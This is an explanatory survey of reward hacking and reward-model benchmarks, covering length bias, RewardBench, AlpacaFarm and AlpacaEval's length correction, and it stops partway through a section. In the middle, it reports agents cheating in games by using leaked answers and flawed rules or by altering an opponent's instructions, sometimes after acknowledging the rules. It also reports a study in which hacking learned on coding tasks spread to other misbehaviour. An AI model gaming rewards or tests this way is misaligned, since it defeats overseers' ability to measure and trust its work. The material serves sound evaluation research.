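Length is the best-studied hack, and its size varies a great deal between datasets. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) used PPO to train 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three preference datasets. WebGPT covers question answering; Stack has answers to technical questions from Stack Exchange, with upvotes as preferences; and RLCD has dialogue replies that a language model wrote when instructed to be helpful or unhelpful.

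To separate the effect of length from other improvements, the researchers sorted outputs by length into bands of 20 tokens and measured how much the reward rose within each band.

| Measure | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer response is preferred | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Average tokens before and after PPO | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
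| Win rate over the supervised model, ordinary PPO | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over the supervised model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

Of the three datasets, WebGPT has the weakest preference for length in its data but by far the strongest dependence on length after training, so a dataset's length bias is a poor guide to how much a policy will exploit length. The estimate that only 2% of WebGPT's reward gain came from something other than length is imprecise, because outputs from before and after PPO rarely had similar lengths. In a run with a stronger KL penalty, where the lengths overlapped more, the share was 15%, still the lowest of the three. Stack's supervised model was already writing close to the length limit, so it had less to gain from longer answers.

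The last row comes from replacing the reward model with a formula that rewards only closeness to a target length. This worked about as well as the learned reward on all three datasets, but length alone does not explain the wins. The longest of eight supervised outputs won only 48% of the time on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD, although these outputs were longer than those of the length-trained policies. The researchers suggest that the KL penalty discouraged padding by repetition and led the policy to add description instead. The judges were language models, which may themselves favour length.

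No remedy worked on every dataset. One remedy was to balance the training data so that longer and shorter responses won equally often. On Stack, this cut the average answer to 148 tokens, and the judges preferred the new policy to ordinary PPO 57% of the time. On RLCD, the reward model still strongly favoured longer responses after balancing, and the new policy won only 44% of the time. On WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. Subtracting a length penalty from the reward stopped training from making progress on WebGPT and Stack.

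For DPO, Park and colleagues added a length term inside the loss:

$$-\log \sigma\big(\text{DPO margin} + \alpha(|y_c| - |y_r|)\big)$$

Here the margin is the difference between the two log-ratios in the ordinary DPO loss, and $|y|$ is the number of tokens. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.05 and the chosen summary is 10 tokens longer than the rejected one. The new term adds 0.5 to the margin, so the pair has less influence on training. If the chosen summary is 10 tokens shorter, the term subtracts 0.5 and the pair has more influence. In effect, length accounts for part of the labeller's choice, and the policy learns from the rest.

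The length penalty shortened outputs on both TL;DR and Anthropic's dialogues. With the same $\beta$, win rates rose slightly on dialogue and fell slightly on TL;DR, but neither change was statistically significant. The penalty's advantage was clearer when comparing policies whose outputs were about the same length. Policies with a weak KL penalty and a length penalty had win rates nearly 20% higher on dialogue and nearly 15% higher on TL;DR than a policy with a strong KL penalty.

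Park and colleagues caution that their method may not prevent forms of exploitation other than verbosity. It could even worsen exploitation on a task like XSum, where policies were already raising their scores by writing shorter summaries.

### When a length penalty creates another problem

Correcting for length can also introduce a new flaw. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on UltraFeedback prompts with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm related to PPO. They subtracted a penalty proportional to the number of tokens and used four random seeds at each penalty strength.

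| Measure | No length penalty | Strongest length penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, open-ended factual questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change. Training without the length penalty changed neither confidence nor TriviaQA accuracy, so the penalty caused the decline. The researchers' explanation is that the policy saved tokens by dropping expressions of doubt, which reward models tend to score lower anyway. This fits the rise in confidence, but the experiment does not rule out that shorter answers also lost accuracy in other ways, such as by including less reasoning.

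A summarisation benchmark would not have shown this, because a summary of a Reddit post reports what someone else wrote. The task gives the policy little reason to state its own confidence and does not test the policy's knowledge. The penalty worked when judged only by the length of the policy's outputs and its score on multiple-choice questions.

Lamparth and colleagues also tested a published correction that estimates how reward rises with length and subtracts the trend. On AlpacaEval's general instructions, it reduced the average correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04 across all prompts pooled together. Among responses to the same prompt, though, it overcorrected, and four of the five reward models now preferred shorter answers. For three of those four, this preference was stronger than their original length bias in either direction. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics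 problems, all five reward models preferred longer answers after the correction.

The paper proves that no test on a fixed set of responses can reliably detect this kind of failure. The proof constructs four cases that differ only in the starting policy and produce identical test results, even when the tester knows every response's true reward. The same correction improves the policy without side effects in the first case, improves it but worsens another trait in the second, replaces one flaw with another in the third, and overshoots in the fourth. The researchers recommend optimising at least two starting policies against the corrected reward and measuring length, confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in the outputs. They surveyed 30 published remedies and found none with enough reported information to meet this standard.

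### Hacks that short summaries leave no room for

Some hacks need a kind of output that isn't part of the TL;DR task. *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes creative-writing policies that add long explanations of how well their text meets the user's request, even when it doesn't. A TL;DR policy limited to about 50 tokens has little room for such explanations.

Professional advice creates other opportunities for reward hacking. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) introduced RewardHackBench, a set of 1,203 pairs in which one response is sound and the other contains a deliberate flaw. The flaws are of 13 types, including false claims of authority, missing steps in an argument, excessive agreement with the user and answers to a slightly different question. For the 784 pairs on law, policy and compliance, two attorneys prepared the sound answers, a language model rewrote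 each one with a single flaw, and law students reviewed the pairs. The two versions are almost equally long on average, so a preference for length can't explain the results.

Eight public reward models preferred the sound response between 67.5% and 84.1% of the time on average, but accuracy varied widely with the type of flaw. One 3-billion-parameter model was right on every pair for one type of faulty reasoning, but on only 21.4% of pairs where the flaw was the removal of necessary caveats. With 70 such pairs, the standard error is about 5 points, so the model clearly preferred answers without the caveats. Larger models were not reliably better, and a 20-billion-parameter model had a lower average than one with 3 billion.

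Liu and colleagues edited each reward model to make it less sensitive to the three or four professional flaws it handled worst. Accuracy on those flaws rose by 21.1 points on average, but accuracy on the other types rose by only about 1 point. A reward model's resistance to one hack is therefore weak evidence about its resistance to another. Because all the benchmark's responses were written in advance, it doesn't measure how often a policy would find the reward models' weaknesses in training.

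Agents, which act through tools over many steps, can also exploit their surroundings. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) gave 12 language models text games and a simulated file system. They planted opportunities to cheat, such as a leaked answer or a flaw in the game's rules, and software recorded whether a model used them. The table shows the share of runs in which each of four models cheated.

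| Model | Leaked answer | Flawed rules | Reading the opponent's instructions | Changing the opponent's instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 28% | 3% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 8% | 34% | 31% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 56% | 32% | 26% | 0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 10% | 28% | 60% | 6% |

The 12 models' hacking rates, averaged over the four kinds of opportunity, ranged from 8.5% to 28.5%. The correlation across models between how often they used leaked answers and how often they used flawed rules was almost zero. Each model had only about 25 runs with flawed rules, so sampling noise may hide a modest relationship, but noise alone is unlikely to explain differences as large as those in the table.

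Some of the recorded cases may not have been deliberate. The standard instructions did not forbid reading other files, and a model might open one while exploring or trigger a flaw by accident. However, some models acknowledged the rules in their reasoning before breaking them. In a test with ten consecutive games, a model that had cheated once nearly always cheated again. Explicitly forbidding hacks reduced them but did not eliminate them.

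Most models also hacked more as the games became harder, for example when they had fewer guesses in a word game. An easy benchmark may therefore understate how often a model will cheat on difficult work. TL;DR is easy and has no files to open or rules to break, so it can't measure this behaviour.

Hacking can also spread beyond the task on which a model learned it. In November 2025, Anthropic researchers published a study in which hacking learned on coding tasks led to other kinds of misbehaviour. Lamparth and colleagues cite the study as evidence that safety training can appear to succeed on prompts like those used in training while misalignment persists on agentic tasks. A benchmark that uses only Reddit summaries to train and test a policy cannot detect that spread.

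## Reward-model benchmarks that cover many tasks

A reward model for a general assistant has to compare code, refusals and mathematical solutions as well as summaries. High accuracy on summaries of Reddit posts is little evidence of accuracy on the other tasks, so researchers have built test sets that cover many kinds of request. RewardBench, released in 2024, was the first of these and is the most widely used.

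### How RewardBench used the older test sets

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) contains 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response, and scores reward models by accuracy. Most of the prompts came from existing tests of language models.

| Section | Pairs | Typical pair |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | Responses from a strong model and a much weaker one |
| Chat Hard | 456 | A response to the question and a polished response to a slightly different one |
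| Safety | 740 | A refusal and a harmful answer, or a useful answer and a needless refusal |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | Correct code and the same code with a bug |

Most of these pairs have a checkable reason for the label, so accuracy can get much closer to 100% than it can on TL;DR. The better responses are also about as long as the worse ones, or shorter, so favouring longer responses doesn't help. The mathematics pairs, however, compare human-written reference solutions with wrong model-written ones, so a reward model might succeed by recognising human writing. The researchers acknowledge that formats in the reasoning section may contain such misleading cues.

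A fifth section, Prior Sets, consists of the older preference test sets. It has 9,000 comparisons from OpenAI's summarisation project, 6,192 from Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues, 1,741 from Stanford Human Preferences and 221 from a smaller Anthropic test. Lambert and colleagues considered these sets noisy and their tasks poorly defined, so they gave the section half weight:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{Chat} + \text{Chat Hard} + \text{Safety} + \text{Reasoning} + 0.5 \times \text{Prior Sets}}{4.5}$$

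The four older sets count equally within their section, so the summaries determine only 1/36 of the score, or 2.8%, even though they make up 45% of all the comparisons. A reward model whose accuracy on summaries fell from 75% to 50%, the level of random guessing, would lose 0.7 points overall.

Lambert and colleagues also estimate that the maximum accuracy on such sets is 60–70%, because labellers disagree. That seems too low for the summaries, since the largest reward models Eisenstein and colleagues trained averaged 71.4% on Reddit comparisons.

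Chat models trained with DPO, scored by their implicit rewards, did well on the new sections but badly on the older sets. Tülu 2 70B scored 97.5% on Chat and 52.8% on Prior Sets. Stable LM 2 12B ranked eighth among the open models despite averaging 48.4% on Prior Sets. Reward models trained as classifiers mostly scored between 70% and 75% on Prior Sets. Some of these classifiers had trained on the same datasets, but the Starling models had not, so familiarity with the data can't explain the whole gap.

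Even within one section, an average can hide very different results. On the safety pairs, UltraRM-13B usually scored answers above refusals, whether or not the request was dangerous. It scored the useful answer higher for 94.8% of harmless but alarming-sounding questions, and the refusal higher for only 18% of dangerous requests.

### What changed in RewardBench 2

Recycled prompts are also a problem because developers may already have trained or tuned their models on them. For *RewardBench 2* (2025), Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues wrote or collected 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions that people had asked chatbots. They checked that none overlapped with 20 common tests of language models. Outside the Ties domain, each prompt has one correct response and three wrong ones.

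| Domain | Prompts | What the reward model has to do | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Notice false statements | Agreement between two language models |
| Precise instructions | 160 | Check a rule such as "Answer without the letter u" | Software, then manual checks |
| Mathematics | 183 | Find the correct solution | Majority vote of models' answers, then manual checks |
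| Safety | 450 | Judge when to refuse | Rubrics and manual checks |
| Focus | 495 | Reject answers to a slightly different question | Wrong answers generated from altered prompts |
| Ties | 102 | Treat equally good answers alike | Manual checks |

Some labels still depend on language models. For factuality, the researchers discarded about 30% of the items because GPT-4o and Claude disagreed about which response was most accurate. The remaining items are more reliable, but their errors are probably easier to spot than those a reward model would encounter in use.

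A response can obey a rule and still be poor. To test rule-following separately from general quality, the researchers took all four responses to each precise-instruction prompt from the same model, which keeps their quality similar. They also removed rules that forced models to write badly, such as starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet.

Ties covers questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow." Part of the score depends on whether every right answer scores higher than every wrong one, and the rest on whether the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. If a reward model gives "red" 5.0, "green" 4.6 and "brown" 3.0, it passes both tests, because the gap of 1.6 between "green" and "brown" is larger than the spread of 0.4 between "red" and "green". If "green" scored only 3.2, the ranking would still be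 correct, but the model would fail the second test. Training on those scores would push a policy to prefer "red" to "green" almost as strongly as "red" to "brown", even though "green" is also right.

*Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) tested four leading reward models on the Ties questions and found them oversensitive, giving clearly different scores to equally valid answers. For all four, grouping similar scores together improved the balance between ignoring meaningless differences and detecting real ones. Pairwise accuracy can't detect this oversensitivity, and TL;DR's forced choices don't measure it either, although many of its pairs contain summaries that are about equally good.

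Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench. Much of that drop may come from the new format, which requires a model to score the correct answer above three wrong ones instead of one. A model that ranks 90% of pairs correctly would do this only 73% of the time if its errors were independent ($0.9^3 = 0.73$), so scores from the two benchmarks are not on the same scale.

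### What the average hides

The table shows five of the six highest-scoring reward models in the 2025 paper. Gemini 2.5 Pro and LMUnit are language models that act as judges.

| Reward model | Focus | Safety | Factuality | Ties | Mathematics | Precise instructions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 98.4 | 96.7 | 84.6 | 81.2 | 77.6 | 66.3 | 84.1 |
| LMUnit, Qwen 2.5 72B | 96.8 | 91.3 | 87.2 | 90.1 | 72.7 | 54.4 | 82.1 |
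| PGRM | 94.2 | 92.9 | 79.4 | 88.9 | 74.0 | 50.6 | 80.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.5 | 88.1 | 75.5 | 81.1 | 89.8 | 61.9 | 79.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 8B | 96.4 | 94.0 | 79.9 | 72.9 | 77.0 | 50.0 | 78.4 |

On Focus, the top-ranked Skywork model almost always recognises an answer to the wrong question (98.4%), but it misses a third of the violations of precise instructions (66.3%). Its Focus score alone would make it look nearly perfect. Its average of 84.1 shows that it isn't, but not where it is weak. PGRM and Gemini 2.5 Pro have almost the same average, yet Gemini scores 16 points higher on mathematics and 14 points lower on Focus, so the choice between them should depend on whether a team is training a mathematics tutor or a chatbot.

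The average also depends on how the domains are weighted. Every domain counts equally, so one Ties prompt has nearly five times the influence of one Focus prompt. If every prompt counted equally, Gemini would score 80.4 and the Qwen3-based Skywork model 84.4, reversing their order.

Small domains make the scores noisier too. The 66.3% score on precise instructions, based on 160 prompts, has a standard error of 3.7 points, compared with 0.6 for the 98.4% score on Focus. If we treat Ties as an ordinary accuracy score, the top model's average has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so its 2-point lead over the next model is not conclusive.

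To see where these profiles come from, Malik and colleagues trained 120 reward models. Starting from one 8-billion-parameter model, they used preference data from Tülu 3, an open post-training project, a collection from Skywork, or both. The best model trained on Tülu data scored 74.3 on factuality and 71.3 on Focus. With Skywork data, the scores were 62.9 and 93.7, and with both datasets they were 73.3 and 88.9. Someone testing only factuality would have concluded that the Tülu data was clearly better, while someone testing only Focus would have concluded the opposite.

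### Predicting best-of-n and PPO results

A benchmark saves effort only if its scores predict how useful a reward model will be. Malik and colleagues first tested this with best-of-n. They had each of 113 reward models pick the best of 16 responses to prompts from seven tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and other skills. The reward models' average scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with their best-of-n results.

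That correlation is strong, but the experiment's setup made a strong correlation more likely. The reward models ranged from very poor to very good, which tends to raise a correlation. The responses also came from a fairly weak policy, the supervised version of Tülu 3 8B. With stronger policies, the researchers found that too many of the 16 responses were correct for the choice of reward model to make a clear difference.

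They then trained the same policy with PPO against 17 of their own reward models and measured its average score on nine tests. Before PPO, the policy averaged 54.1.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu-based, trained on data including Tülu's | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Tülu-based, poor models trained on flipped labels | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
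| Tülu-based, trained only on Skywork data | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Based on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The nine models in the first row span nearly 19 points on the benchmark but only 1.2 points after PPO. The correlation between the two scores is about −0.26, which is indistinguishable from zero with nine models. The worst reward models did score low on the benchmark. One scored 6.1, far below the 25 expected from guessing, and the policy trained against it got much worse.

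How well the benchmark seems to predict PPO results depends on which reward models are in the sample. The correlation is 0.72 across all 17 models but drops to 0.21 without the worst one.

The PPO comparison may also understate the differences between reward models, because it uses only the best checkpoint from several training runs for each one. A reward model that leads the policy to a good result and then makes the policy worse would look as good as one that remains reliable throughout.

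The last row of the table is the most surprising. The Llama-based reward models had the highest benchmark scores and the best best-of-16 results, but the policies trained against them hardly improved. Differences in training data can't fully account for this. One Llama-based model and two Tülu-based ones were each trained for one epoch on the same data with the same learning rate. The Llama-based model scored 69.5 on the benchmark, and the policy trained against it scored 56.4. The other two models scored about 60 or lower, and their policies scored 59.5 and 60.3.

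Malik and colleagues conclude that the reward model should come from the same lineage as the policy. Lineage here includes post-training, so Tülu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct belong to different lineages even though they share a Llama base. They advise developers to train their own model with a high-scoring reward model's recipe instead of using its published weights. Mismatched lineages remained a problem when they weakened the KL penalty, but they tested only one policy and three reward models from the other lineage.

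The researchers do not establish why lineage matters. One possible reason is that reward models tend to favour text from their own base model, which they found in a separate test of 977 prompts. Best-of-n can choose only among responses that the Tülu policy already generates, but PPO could gradually move the policy towards text that a Llama-based reward model scores highly, whether or not that text is better.

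Accuracy also counts all mistakes equally. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that the usual measures are wrong to count every departure from the true reward as harmful, because errors differ in how they affect training. For example, if a reward model misranks two responses that the policy never writes, its accuracy falls but training is unaffected.

### Other ways to build the test

Two other benchmarks from 2024, RM-Bench and RMB, were built differently. As Malik and colleagues describe them, RM-Bench reuses RewardBench's prompts but varies the style and length of the responses, to test whether a reward model can recognise an error in a well-presented response. RMB starts from real chatbot conversations and uses a language model's judgments as labels.

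*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced a third benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations. One part has 16,038 votes by users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. The other part has 2,555 prompts from five tests with checkable answers, each with 32 responses from a single model.

| Benchmark | Prompts | What decides the correct response | Responses per prompt |
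|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Existing tests | Mostly a checkable fault in the other response | 2 |
| RM-Bench | RewardBench's | An error in the other response, across several styles | 2 |
| RMB | Chatbot conversations | A language model's judgment | More than 2 in some sets |
| Preference Proxy Evaluations, votes | Chatbot Arena | One user's vote | 2 |
| Preference Proxy Evaluations, correctness | Five existing tests | An automatic check | 32 |
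| RewardBench 2 | Mostly unpublished questions | Different checks for each domain | 4, except in Ties |

With 32 responses per prompt, researchers can look for overoptimisation without training a policy. On programming problems, many reward models chose worse answers as the number of candidates grew.

Using checkable answers avoids the subjectivity of votes but limits the benchmark to questions that have such answers. Votes can cover anything people ask, though they are noisy, as the labels in TL;DR are. The most accurate trained reward model that Frick and colleagues tested agreed with 66.6% of the votes, not far from the accuracies reported for Reddit summaries.

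To check their benchmark, the researchers trained policies using nine reward models. Each reward model scored 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and the researchers used its scores to train a copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO. Visitors to Chatbot Arena then compared the policies, casting 12,190 votes. The policies' ratings ranged from 1172 to 1216, compared with 1178 for the original model. On the usual Elo scale, the top policy would beat the bottom one about 56% of the time. Four policies were rated slightly below the original model, including the one trained with the largest reward model, which has 340 billion parameters.

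Accuracy on the human votes predicted these ratings best, with a correlation of 0.77. Using each reward model's accuracy in its weakest categories instead of its average accuracy raised this to 0.80. Frick and colleagues suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one domain, which is a good reason to test several. By contrast, a reward model's ability to reproduce the overall ranking of 20 chatbots was almost unrelated to the ratings. Errors on individual responses can cancel out in a ranking of chatbots, but each one can still harm training.

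With only nine reward models, a standard 95% interval around 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95, so the difference between 0.77 and 0.80 is weak evidence for using the weakest category. The experiment also used only DPO on a fixed set of responses, so it can't show whether the benchmark predicts PPO results.

RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the ratings in the same experiment. However, Frick and colleagues had chosen reward models already near the top of RewardBench. Differences among the top scorers may reflect little more than noise or tuning to the benchmark, so the negative correlation doesn't mean low scorers would have done better.

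### Correct choices for the wrong reasons

Newer reward models often write an explanation before choosing a response, so researchers can test the explanation as well as the choice. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes two replies to a user who froze during a presentation, one sympathetic and the other a lecture about the amygdala. The reward model correctly prefers the sympathetic reply, but it does so because that reply has bullet points. Training on that judgment could teach a policy to use bullet points.

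Lai and colleagues call a judgment spuriously correct if the choice is right but the explanation misses the reason given in a reference explanation. Their fidelity score is the share of all judgments in which both the choice and the explanation are right. They compared two reward models on HelpSteer3, a human preference dataset.

| Reward model | Label accuracy | Correct choices with a wrong explanation | Fidelity score |
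|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1% | 40.0% | 44.5% |
| RRM-32B | 74.7% | 59.0% | 30.6% |

Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B also had nearly equal label accuracy on two other benchmarks. When the researchers used each model to train an 8-billion-parameter policy, the reward rose in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on outside tests, while the one trained with RRM-32B got worse.

Across the reward models in the study, the trained policies' average performance had a correlation of 0.366 with label accuracy on HelpSteer3 and 0.947 with fidelity. The difference depends heavily on RRM-32B. For the six other reward models, whose full results the paper lists, the correlations are 0.81 for label accuracy and 0.90 for fidelity. Checking explanations clearly helped identify one bad reward model that label accuracy did not reveal, but the evidence that fidelity is better at ranking the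 rest is much weaker.

Gemini 3 Pro also wrote the reference explanations and judged whether other models' explanations matched them. It had the lowest rate of spurious correctness of any model tested, at 5.6% on HelpSteer3. That is to be expected, since the reference explanations were its own, though the researchers checked its judgments against people's. A stronger result is that training reward models on explanations as well as labels produced better policies. With 14-billion-parameter reward models, the policy averaged 61.7 across eight tests, compared with 59.4 when training used labels alone.

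This method can't assess the reward models in most TL;DR experiments because those models output only a number. Lai and colleagues also tested RewardBench 2, but they split each prompt into three pairs and left out Ties. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose correctly in 90.1% of those pairs but averaged 79.2% on the same five domains in the original four-way format, so a score above 90% on "RewardBench 2" may come from the paired version.

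### Different users, different answers

All of these benchmarks are built on the assumption that one response is better for everyone, but people might disagree even about the two wedding summaries. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,830 pairs in which the preferred response meets one user's stated needs and the other does not address them. The questions are about arts, lifestyle and society.

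The researchers wanted the two responses to differ only in how well they suited the user. On a scale of 1 to 5, human annotators gave the preferred responses about 4.9 for meeting the user's needs and the others about 1.5. But they also rated the preferred responses higher for general helpfulness (4.89 to 4.97, against 4.30 to 4.55), so general quality is still a clue to which response is correct.

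That clue matters because the reward models normally received no information about the user, so they could succeed only by judging general quality or needs that most people share. Gemini 3 Flash, which had also written the responses, achieved the study's highest accuracy, 75.9% on lifestyle questions. Adding the user's past questions to the prompt lowered accuracy. Having a separate model turn this history into a list of likely needs recovered the loss and often raised accuracy above the original level.

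Ma and colleagues also tested whether their benchmark predicts the quality of personalised answers, using six reward models and a policy with 500 million parameters. The rank correlation was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. Two earlier personalised test sets had lower correlations, from 0.03 to 0.14, but with only six reward models, none of these correlations is distinguishable from zero. The researchers cite narrow confidence intervals around each reward model's accuracy, but these depend on the number of test pairs and don't make up for having so few reward models.

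### The case for specialised tests

A broad benchmark can devote only a few prompts to any one skill. RewardHackBench, which uses deliberately flawed professional advice, showed how specific a reward model's weaknesses can be. Gehrmann (2025) argues in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* that researchers already have good tools for many specialised judgments, because people who evaluate translations and summaries have spent years building automatic metrics. Papers on reward models rarely cite work on these metrics.

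One of Gehrmann's examples is a multilingual version of RewardBench in which reward models choose the better of two translations. Its creators had concluded that difficult translations needed more sophisticated methods. Gehrmann tested CometKiwi, a 550-million-parameter translation metric from 2022, on the difficult pairs.

| Translation | GPT-4o | Aya Expanse 32B | CometKiwi |
|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | 71% | 62% | 59% |
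| English to German | 61% | 69% | 68% |
| Chinese to English | 77% | 76% | 59% |
| English to Chinese | 80% | 79% | 86% |

The small metric beats the language models only on English-to-Chinese translation. It nearly matches the better language model on English-to-German and is clearly worse on translation into English. These results are a good reason to include such metrics as baselines, but they don't show that the metrics are generally better, even within translation.

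The second example, SEAHORSE, is closer to the Reddit task. It is a large collection of human judgments about summaries, including whether the source article supports what a summary says. On 7,793 of these judgments, a dedicated model trained on SEAHORSE had a correlation of 0.59 with the human ratings. None of the language models that Gehrmann prompted as judges exceeded 0.50, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Those two agreed with each other 89% of the time, compared with 73% for the human raters, so two judge models can agree without being right.

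The dedicated model had an advantage because it was trained on labels from the same project, and it may have learned the raters' habits as well as what makes a summary accurate. Gehrmann tested prompted language models rather than reward models trained to output a score, so the results are little evidence of how such reward models would compare. They still suggest that a team working on summaries should try a summarisation metric before relying on a reward model's position on a general leaderboard.

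Specialised benchmarks still need a good measure of success. *PRMB* (2026) tests reward models on long counselling conversations and checks its rankings against best-of-16 results. It scores those results with BERTScore, an automatic measure of text similarity. The researchers acknowledge that BERTScore does not fully capture whether a reply is therapeutically appropriate. A reward model could therefore rank well on both parts of the test by favouring conventional wording and still choose replies that a therapist would reject.

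## Training and judging policies on many tasks

A reward-model benchmark uses existing responses. Training a policy and testing it on many tasks also requires varied training prompts, preferences between the answers, and a judge that can compare new answers to every kind of request. Few research groups can pay people for all of this, so language models do most of the labelling and judging. A typical experiment trains on the UltraFeedback dataset and reports win rates on AlpacaEval 2 or Arena-Hard.

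### UltraFeedback and its single labeller

*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) collects answers to 63,967 prompts from six public datasets, which include chatbot conversations, questions with false premises and standard language tasks. Four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, answered each prompt. GPT-4 received the four answers together and scored each from 1 to 5 on instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. The scores yield 340,025 preference pairs.

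To compare GPT-4's judgments with people's, the researchers had three students judge 400 pairs, only 100 of them from UltraFeedback. On average, GPT-4 agreed with a student 59.7% of the time, and two students agreed with each other 56.1% of the time. (The paper lists slightly higher averages for the students because it includes their agreement with GPT-4.) Ties were allowed, so random guessing would give about 33% agreement.

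A reward model trained on a language model's preference labels for many tasks can judge Reddit summaries reasonably well. One such model, with 13 billion parameters and trained only on UltraFeedback, agreed with 66.8% of OpenAI's summary comparisons. Adding human datasets, including those comparisons, to the training data raised this to 74.0%. On the WebGPT answers, which neither version had trained on, the two scored 65.1% and 65.2%. The human data seem to have improved accuracy on the datasets they came from, but little elsewhere.

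### AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators

If a model supplies the labels, an experiment may favour methods that people would not. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) tested this by running the same training methods with human and simulated labels. They used 10,000 instructions for supervised fine-tuning, 10,000 for preferences and 20,000 for methods such as PPO that need only prompts. They simulated 13 annotators by combining different language models and prompts, and flipped 25% of the training labels to imitate human inconsistency. A thousand simulated training labels cost $6, compared with $300 for human ones.

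Before any flipping, the simulated annotators agreed with the majority of three people 65% of the time, about as often as another person did (66%). The simulated and human rankings of models matched more closely, with a rank correlation of 0.98. But four of the ten models with both scores were ready-made, including GPT-4 and a LLaMA model with no fine-tuning, which are easy to rank. Without these four, the correlation is 0.94, and only four of the remaining six models had learned from preferences. The simulation ranked those preference-trained models in the same order as people did, with PPO first. DPO tied with PPO in the simulation but was not tested with people, so this validation doesn't show which method people would prefer.

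Quark and reward conditioning had worked on simpler tasks, but on the broader task in the simulation they did no better than supervised fine-tuning.

Replacing the 13 simulated annotators with a single GPT-4 prompt gave labels that agreed with people more often, but made the experiments less realistic. With human labels, and with the varied, noisy labels from the simulated annotators, win rates rose and then fell as optimisation continued. With the single prompt, win rates did not fall, and best-of-1024 looked much better than PPO, contrary to the human results. The researchers suggest that inconsistent labels produce a worse reward model, which a policy overoptimises sooner. UltraFeedback's labels also come from GPT-4 alone, so experiments that train on them and use a similar judge may understate overoptimisation.

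However, realistic noise makes the trained policy worse. People preferred the PPO policy trained on noisy simulated labels to the reference model only 43% of the time, compared with 50% for PPO trained on the single GPT-4 prompt and 55% for PPO trained on human labels. The supervised model they all started from scored 44%. Developers can use the simulation to choose a training method, but they then need to retrain the policy on better labels.

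### How AlpacaEval 2 corrects for length

AlpacaEval grew out of the same project and has 805 instructions. In version 2, GPT-4 Turbo writes the answers that a policy's answers are compared with, and also judges them. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed how easily length could change the result. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own ordinary answers is 50% by definition. Instructing it to be as detailed as possible raised this to 64.3%, and asking for concise answers lowered it to 22.9%.

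Their correction estimates what the judge would prefer if both answers were equally long. It uses logistic regression, as the correction for Reddit summaries did in 2020, and predicts the probability that policy $m$ beats baseline $b$ on instruction $x$:

$$P(m \text{ wins}) = \sigma\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi \tanh\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s} + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\gamma_x\right)$$

The $\theta$ terms represent general quality, $\ell$ is the length of an answer, and $s$ is the standard deviation of the length differences. The last term accounts for how hard each instruction is for the baseline. After fitting the regression to the judge's decisions, the researchers set the length term to zero and average the predicted probabilities over all 805 instructions.

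Suppose the terms other than length add up to −0.4, $\phi$ is 0.8, and the policy's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The length term is then $0.8 \times \tanh(1) = 0.61$, and the predicted chance of winning is 55%, compared with 40% if the length term were zero. An answer two standard deviations longer would get a length term of only 0.77, because tanh levels off.

With the correction, GPT-4 Turbo's scores under the same instructions ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The correction also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena's human ratings from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, though the improvement was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). Open models trained with RLHF lost the most places on the leaderboard, which suggests that some had benefited from the judge's bias toward long answers.

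Developers could still exploit the correction. The researchers cut nearly all of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only answers that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression then attributed the losses to the answers' short length. Without a safeguard, the correction raised the win rate of these mostly useless answers from 3.7% to 25.9%. Penalising large values of $\phi$ reduced it to 12.2%.

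### Harder prompts in Arena-Hard

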